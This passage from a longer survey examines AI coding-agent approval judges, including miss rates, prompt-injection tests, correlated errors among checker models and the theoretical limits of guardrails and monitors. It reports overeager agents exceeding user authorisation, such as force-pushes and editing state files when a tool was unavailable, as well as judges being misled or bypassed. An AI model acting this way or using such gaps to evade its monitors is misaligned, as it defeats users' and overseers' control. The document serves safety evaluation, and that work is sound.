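The judge therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's real request. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual three steps. When the subagent finishes, the judge reviews its work in case something the subagent read has misled it. If the judge finds a problem in this review, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

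When the judge blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the judge lacks information about the company's systems, such as which servers belong to it.

The limit also stops an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful. But as with the repeated plans in Blocksworld, each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, so three attempts can be enough to get a harmful action approved.

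In March, Claude Code ended a run if it reached the limit with no user present. The current version only refuses the action and lets the agent continue. If the judge gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas LangChain's sample judge let an empty answer through.

### The March figures and the cost of stage two

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions. One contained 10,000 tool calls from its employees' normal work. Another had 52 real *overeager* actions, in which Claude had tried to help but gone further than the user wanted. The last had 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

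| | Normal calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two sees only what stage one has flagged. It can release an action that stage one would have blocked, but it can't block one that stage one has allowed. It therefore lowers the false positive rate and can only raise the false negative rate. If *m*₁ is the share of dangerous actions that stage one misses and *m*₂ the share of the flagged ones that stage two releases, then

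overall miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

Out of 100 overeager actions, stage one would let through about 7 and flag the other 93. Stage two would release about 10 of those 93, so about 17 would get through in total. Out of 1,000 normal calls, stage one would flag 85, and stage two would release all but 4. Most developers would probably accept this trade-off, since they would soon go back to switching off the checks if the tool blocked one normal call in twelve.

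The 17 percent miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 examples, 9 of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The set is small because it gains an example only when Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone notices.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. LeanGuard's experiment had a similar weakness, because it also relied on a model to decide whether a customer had agreed.

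Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and some customers do this. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when he works on such systems so that he can check each call himself.

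Gusto also found that about 10 percent of its sessions included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the judge is useful, but false positives alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 25 harmless calls would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one denial.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

A judge that replaces human approval should be compared with what people catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research company, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands.

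The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89 percent. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the judge missed, so using the testers as a second check would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 percent.

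That is mainly because the testers missed so much overall. If their misses had been unrelated to the judge's, the two would still have missed about 100 of the same commands, compared with the actual 110. There is also some sign that the same commands were hard for both, because the testers stopped 15 percent of the commands the judge caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. This difference would be unlikely by chance if all the commands were different. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two hard ones could account for the difference.

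People who had fewer requests to review might have been a better second check. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A person who saw only the few actions the judge was unsure about would probably pay more attention to each.

The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Developers may be more careful with their own code. However, real users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones users would catch. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command.

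The swapped commands may also have been easier for the judge to catch than real mistakes. A command unrelated to the task stands out, whereas an overeager action usually looks like a sensible way to finish it. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so it can't show how many harmless ones the judge would have blocked to reach 89 percent.

### Other tests by Anthropic and its contractors

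Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

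Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the judge, and Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. This figure includes the attacks Anthropic had used, but the improved judge also caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed.

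Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against the same models without auto mode, the injections succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test shows little about what the judge adds. Willison (2026), who proposed the two-model design behind CaMeL, responded that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher published an attack later in August that was not among the 72. It worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version.

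### Two independent evaluations

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that vendors' tests cover one agent on a closed set of examples. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published the earliest independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 routine system administration requests whose goal was clear but whose exact target, scope or level of risk was not. The agent's responses contained 253 actions that changed something.

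Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reached the judge. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. In clean-up tasks, where this happened most, auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the unauthorised actions.

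The judge also did badly on the 160 actions it checked. It missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately made every request ambiguous. Their results fit Anthropic's finding that the judge is weakest at judging what a user has consented to. Anthropic has since changed both the judge and its rules, so the current version may do better.

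*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) examines harm that a command's text doesn't reveal. It gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles the program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. It may remove only the build files in one project and the entire source code in another, but a judge that reads only the command gets the same text in both cases.

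The researchers built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what it changes, then gives a model judge a short report. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. They compared Caper with auto mode on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which a careless solution causes harm, and on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of those 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

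| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The study tested auto mode's rules and structure with other companies' models, using GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it. The version without approval (the top row) ran in a different program, which makes it less comparable with the other two. Those two used the same agent, judge model and program, so the difference between them comes from the approval method.

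A stricter judge would not have solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues ran Caper's judge with the full conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, yet 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0 and 7.8 percent.

Caper gives up some of the protection that auto mode gets by withholding text. Its judge reads tool results and details of changed files, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could plant instructions there, but they did not test such an attack. Caper also can't undo anything that has left the isolated copy, so it must cut off network access while a command runs.

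### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, where it can normally edit the project's files and run local commands without approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent acts as the judge and reviews only requests to go beyond these limits, such as using the network or changing a file outside the project.

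*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
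|---|---|---|
| What runs without the judge | Actions the rules allow; edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| What the judge reads | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls, tool results |
| Can the judge investigate? | No, but the program supplies some facts | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
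| When repeated denials stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

The sandbox limits what a command can do however it is written, so Codex relies less on the judge to predict the command's effects. But a command that destroys files inside the project never reaches the judge. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would have stayed inside its sandbox. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

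OpenAI's judge for Codex sees tool results, while Anthropic's judge for Claude Code doesn't. Tool results can show where a job number came from or whether a repository is public, but they can also contain a prompt injection. The Codex judge also sees the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, so the agent can give the judge reasons to approve an action. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a judge that receives less text, and Anthropic's finding that less text worked better applies to its own model and instructions.

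Trębacz and colleagues report that the judge caught 90.3 percent of artificial overeager actions. Anthropic's judge caught 83 percent of real ones, which may be harder to catch. In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, the judge also caught 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2 percent when the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data, although the researchers considered many of the additional missed attacks too minor to block.

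The judge also approved 99.1 percent of requests that users had approved themselves. Some of the other 0.9 percent may have been correct rejections, since people who click through requests sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

The only direct comparison of the two products is one that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The prompt injections that never succeeded against Claude in auto mode succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, and 19.03 percent with full access. We can't credit the judge alone with the difference between the two Codex rates, because full access also removes the sandbox. The gap between the products also doesn't show which judge is better, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a judge. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

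OpenAI's testers found cases where the judge could be misled into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where the judge doesn't review its actions.

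## How often a checker shares the errors of the model it checks

Claude Code and Codex both rely on one language model to catch another's mistakes, and such a check is worth less if the judge would have made the same mistakes itself. If *e* is the share of outputs that are bad and *m* is the checker's false negative rate, or miss rate, then

share of outputs that are bad and get released = *e* × *m*

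Here *m* is the miss rate on the drafting model's own mistakes, which can be much higher than the rate on a public test set.

Adding a second checker seems an obvious safeguard. If the controller releases an output only when both checkers pass it, then

share of outputs that are bad and get released = *e* × *m*₁ × *c*

Here *m*₁ is the first checker's miss rate, and *c* is the share of its misses that the second checker also misses. Suppose that 100 outputs are bad and each checker misses 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker misses a fifth of the first checker's 20, so 4 bad outputs get through. If it misses 15 of those 20, 15 get through, and the second checker has stopped only 5 bad outputs beyond the 80 that the first one stopped.

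A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker blocks 5 percent of the 900 good outputs and their false alarms are unrelated, the two together block about 88 good outputs, compared with 45 for one checker alone. Some second checks add little simply because they miss so much, as the human testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with a two-program variant, which disconnected if the programs disagreed. Reliability estimates for such systems had assumed that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson,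 1986) tested that assumption.

Researchers gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each student's program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

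Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Using programmers from different universities didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 71 cases, and two Irvine programs also failed on every one of them.

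The researchers found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

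Knight and Leveson suggest some parts of the problem may have been harder for all the programmers. Compilers and tests may also have caught the faults that only one programmer made and missed the ones that several shared. Both explanations could apply to language models too.

The experiment covered only one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that extra versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

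### The same wrong answers

Language models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random wrong choices would match 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance.

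Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where agreement was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A more accurate judge can therefore make fewer errors, but those errors can be more like the ones other accurate models make.

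A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more agreement on wrong answers. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

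These figures are not miss rates, but they help determine one. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and passes the draft if the two answers match. It then passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake:

*m* = share of the model's errors on which the checker is also wrong × share of those where both give the same wrong answer

If the checker is wrong on half of the questions the model gets wrong, and the two give the same answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the checker misses 30 percent of the model's errors. If they give the same answer 87 percent of the time, it misses about 44 percent.

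Kim and colleagues used individual models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or model family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that read free-text answers and had no answer key. To compare judges with the models they judged, the researchers first measured how far two models agree beyond chance:

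similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that each get 90 percent of four-option questions right agree on about 81.3 percent of them, nearly always because both are right. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 90 percent have a similarity of 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models still count as similar if they favour different answers by only a small margin.

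Nine judge models scored 39 models on 8,707 questions, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This was partly because those models were more accurate, but with accuracy controlled for, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got 51 percent correct on the multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

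Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that similarity causes higher scores.

Earlier research focused on judges that favour their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes *self-preference* (rating one's own output above other texts) from *self-recognition* (identifying one's own text). A model can prefer its own text without recognising it, perhaps because the text contains claims that the model would make again. Hiding who wrote a text may therefore not remove the bias, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a different but similar judge may not either.

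### Nine judges and about two votes

Some developers use a panel of judges and take a majority vote. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, the panel is worth

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges provide nine independent votes when their errors are unrelated (a correlation of 0), but only one when they are always wrong on the same items (a correlation of 1).

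In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer for each pair. The average correlation (*r*) between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because their combined worth can't exceed 1 ÷ *r*, or about 2.6 votes.

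All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. When all nine chose the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. A developer who treated unanimous approval as near certainty would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of error.

The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs and its best member on 71.8 percent. In three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Without an answer key, though, a developer can't identify the best judge, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice. Neither new wording nor a higher sampling temperature made the judges more independent, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

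Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of material.

Members of other panels also share errors, to different degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping products, 21 judges were worth only about 2.6, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. A panel can therefore be useful even when its members share many errors, as long as nobody counts their votes as separate opinions. The same caution applies to Amazon's translators, which can agree on a misreading.

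### When one model writes the program and its tests

Coding agents often write a program and then the tests for it. Suppose an agent writes the online shop's refund program and mistakenly refuses refunds on day 30, the last day they should be allowed. If it writes the tests after reading this program, it may enter "no refund on day 30" as the correct result, and the program will pass despite the error.

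Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often tests written by models miss faults in programs written by models. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for Python tasks and asked the models to write tests for them. A fault counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the program caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests written from the task description alone in a new conversation.

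The tests based on the description caught more faults than the other tests, although there were no more of them and they didn't run more of the program's code. They often exercised the faulty behaviour less than the other tests did. This suggests that the other tests frequently reached the fault but had the wrong expected result. Having the model reason step by step or review its own tests did not eliminate the difference.

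In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98 percent of individual tests written from faulty code exposed the fault. This isn't directly comparable with the 14 percent, where one good test in a set was enough.

Even tests based only on the description missed about three quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that few of the benchmarks' own tests detect. But a model that misunderstands a task when writing code may well misunderstand it again when writing tests.

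*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models and whole software projects. Four models wrote tests from a specification, and the researchers ran the tests on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs for the same request. They could measure how many wrong programs the tests rejected, but only in projects where the model that wrote the tests had also written a wrong program.

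| Model that wrote the tests | Test sets that passed the correct program | Test sets that failed wrong programs | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Fable 5's tests rejected few of the wrong programs. GPT-5.6's tests rejected about half of them, but they passed the correct program only 30.1 percent of the time, so a rejection was weak evidence that a program was wrong. A test may reject a correct program because the model misread the specification, or because the test requires a detail that the specification left open. There is little data on wrong programs, as the last column shows. Between 11 and 24 percent of the test sets could not run, which may account for some of the rejections.

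*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared tests written by the model that wrote a program with tests written by a new session of that model and by another company's model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. The researchers then ran each set of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Typical extra tokens per run |
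|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, in the session that wrote the program | 85.1% | – |
| New Sonnet 5.5 session, specification only | 90.6% | 67,400 |
| New Sonnet 5.5 session, specification and program | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| New Sonnet 5.5 session, specification first and program later | 95.4% | 125,900 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and program later | 85.1% | 69,800 |

The new session did better mainly because it tested things that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, the builder's tests never covered the rule that a repeated payment request must not charge a user twice, even if the user has started a new session. The builder and the most thorough new session had the same result on 34 of the 46 faults, so the improvement depended on a minority of them.

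The builder never wrote a faulty program in this study, so the experiment couldn't show whether the same misunderstanding would appear in both the program and its tests. The new sessions also did a lot of extra work, which may explain some of the gain.

None of these experiments had people write a competing set of tests. Konstantinou and colleagues used the benchmarks' own tests to select the faults, which is the only reason those tests caught every one.

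### New sessions and judges from other companies

There is a plausible argument for having a new session review a model's plan, and for using several kinds of model as reviewers. A new session did not take part in the conversation that produced the plan, so a mistake or planted instruction in that conversation has less influence on it. A harmful plan would have to mislead every reviewer to be approved, and models with different training should be harder to mislead in the same way. But reviewers still read the plan, so persuasive wording in it can affect their verdicts.

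In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, starting a new session made little difference if the model could still read the faulty program. The tests it wrote detected faults at a rate about 13 points lower than tests based on the description alone, roughly the same loss as when the original conversation continued. Most of the benefit of working from the description in a new session therefore came from leaving out the program.

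Sion and April's new sessions did well even when they read the program, but those programs contained no mistakes to copy. Models also tend to miss errors in their own output, which is another reason to expect a new session to help. But a new session uses the same trained model, so it can't remove misconceptions learned in training.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges from different model families share fewer errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli's figures were much closer together, at about 0.44 and 0.39, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear family effect on one dataset,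 but the ten judges were still worth only 3.36 independent votes there.

A rough calculation shows what these correlations would mean for the two checkers that each miss 20 of 100 bad outputs. When both have the same miss rate *m*, the share of one checker's misses that the other repeats is

*c* = *m* + *r* × (1 − *m*)

| Relationship between the two checkers | Correlation | Bad outputs that both miss |
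|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 4 |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 9 |
| Different families, Kohli | 0.39 | 10 |
| Same family, Kohli | 0.44 | 11 |
| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 12 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 20 |

These correlations come from classification tasks and include wrong rejections as well as misses, so the numbers are only illustrative. They suggest that a second checker from another family would stop about half of what the first one missed, and one from the same family somewhat less.

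A checker from a different model family may also be weaker. GPT-5.5's tests caught fewer planted faults than the new Sonnet session's tests, and did no better on any individual fault. Sion and April compared only one model from each company, so they can't separate the effect of company from that of ability. A developer choosing between two checkers would do best to try both on real mistakes by the drafting model and count how many each one misses.

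### Less text and outside evidence

Withholding some text from a checker can make it more independent by keeping it from adopting the drafting model's interpretation. Anthropic found this with auto mode, whose judge caught overreach better when it wasn't shown the agent's explanations and tool results.

Starting with the specification alone can also help a checker notice ambiguities in it. Sion and April deliberately left some points in a specification open, such as whether a payment request with an empty identifier is valid. In most runs, Sonnet sessions that started with the specification alone raised this question. The builder and the sessions that saw the program from the start never did. GPT-5.5 never did either, although it also started with the specification.

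Withholding context from the judge may leave it without facts it needs, such as the age of an order. A sensible compromise is to provide the original request and trusted records but leave out the drafting model's justification for its answer.

Outside evidence has the best chance of catching an error that several models share. If the order record shows that the headphones arrived 38 days ago, a date comparison will reject the refund even if every model on a panel would have approved it. The CRITIC experiments showed the same advantage for search, and the Blocksworld experiments showed it for an exact plan checker. Search results can be wrong too, but their errors often have different causes from the model's, so the two are less likely to fail together.

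The code that collects such evidence also needs testing. Sion and April's program could not run one common type of test and recorded every such test as a failure. If its results had been used to decide what to release, the most thorough Sonnet tests would have blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. With the fault corrected, they would still have done so in 8 runs. Fewer than 1 percent of the tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a program.

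## What a checker can and cannot decide in principle

Better models, rules and code could prevent many of the failures described so far. But no algorithm, and therefore no checker, can answer certain questions correctly for every text. Amer, Kinczel and Long examine what this means for language models in their November 2026 preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which builds on theorems from the 1930s and 1950s and on later work in computer security.

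### Exact checkers and decidable rules

In the preprint, a rule is the set of all texts it forbids. A checker is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always answers "block" or "pass". A *sound* checker blocks every forbidden output. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything. An *exact* checker also passes every permitted output, so its false negative and false positive rates are both zero. A rule is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly report, for any text and in a finite number of steps, whether the rule forbids it.

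The main theorem is that, for a model that can produce every possible text of any length, an exact checker exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

If the rule is decidable, the checker can simply run the deciding algorithm on each output. To prove the converse, suppose that someone already has an exact checker. They could use it to decide the rule for any text:

1. Choose a text, such as a program that nobody has classified.
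2. Run the model with one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces exactly that text. The search must end, because the model can produce every text.
3. Give the checker the text and the prompt that led to it.
4. If the checker blocks the text, the rule forbids it. If the checker passes it, the rule permits it.

Decidability requires only that the search end, even if it could take longer than the age of the universe. So if no algorithm can decide the rule, it can't have an exact checker.

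Every checker for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of those texts with the right verdicts would correct them all, and the checker would then decide the rule, which is impossible. A sound checker never passes a forbidden text, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

### A banned phrase and a program's behaviour

Suppose the online shop bans the phrase "full refund". A program can check this rule exactly by scanning a reply once for those words, so the rule is decidable. A rule that uses some context, such as banning "refund" unless the next word is "policy", can be checked the same way. But the check covers only the wording, so a reply that promises a refund in other words, such as "We'll make this right on your card", would still pass.

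Suppose the model writes programs for the shop, and the rule forbids any program that would delete the order database. Searching for a delete command isn't enough, because a program may contain one and never execute it.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. If there were such an algorithm, someone could write a program that applied it to its own code and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. To see why this *halting problem* makes the deletion rule undecidable, take any program P and put it inside another one:

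```
run P, with no access to the database
delete the order database
```

Suppose a program runs another program, P, and then deletes a database that P cannot access. It deletes the database only if P finishes, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program deletes the database would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument applies to any model that can write this program with any P inserted, even if the model cannot produce every text.

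If a program deletes the database, running it on a copy will eventually show this. But if it has deleted nothing after a day, it may be safe or it may still delete the data later. A checker can decide whether a program deletes the database within its first million steps, because it can run the program for that long. Caper's trial runs similarly show only what a command does in one run.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this result. If a question about what programs compute has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it for every program. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the theorem to models that write code and concluded that no filter can reliably detect every forbidden program. Amer and colleagues extended it to the actions a program takes, since a program can do harm without returning a result.

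The theorem also applies to truth. No exact checker exists for a rule that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and allows every true one. An exact checker does exist if the statements use addition but not multiplication.

### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

The deletion rule is much easier to enforce while the program is running. A *monitor* watches a program's actions and can stop each one before it takes effect, so it doesn't need to predict whether P will finish. If P runs forever, the program never reaches the deletion. If P finishes, the monitor stops the deletion that comes next.

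Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the rule forbids. When the rule is a list of harmful actions, the monitor only has to look up the next action. They therefore favour controlling what an agent does over judging in advance the text that requests it. Every action must pass through the monitor, and the monitor must be able to stop it. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't meet this condition, because edits inside the project bypass its judge.

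The theory of such monitors comes from computer security. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that can only stop a program. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at some point during a single run. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which the monitor can enforce by remembering whether the program has read one. A monitor can't enforce a rule that everyone must eventually get access to a resource, because access might still come after any wait, but it can enforce a maximum waiting time.

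Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), showed that checks before a program runs can enforce exactly the decidable rules. Monitors, which check a program as it runs, can also enforce some undecidable rules, such as a ban on writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer. The paper also corrected Schneider's earlier account, which had included rules that no real monitor could enforce.

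*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that send e-mail and make payments. A program can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. A ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because a fallible judge has to recognise the personal data. A program that can only allow or block actions can't ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. It can't reverse a payment already made, and blocking a payment may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

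Monitoring is also less useful when the harm is in the text. Sending a message to a customer is an ordinary action, so the monitor has to judge the message itself and has the same limit as any other checker. The attacks that got through in the LeanGuard tests did their harm in the agent's replies. But if the message is a script for another computer, a monitor on that computer can still stop the script's harmful actions.

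Some violations show up only when runs are compared. Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why she is busy. She is free on Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday if her Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, but Wednesday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but comparing them shows that the reason affected the choice. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time can't catch any such violation unless it also blocks some acceptable runs. They also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost every action when shown each one separately, but flagged the problem when shown both runs together.

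### Checking the checker

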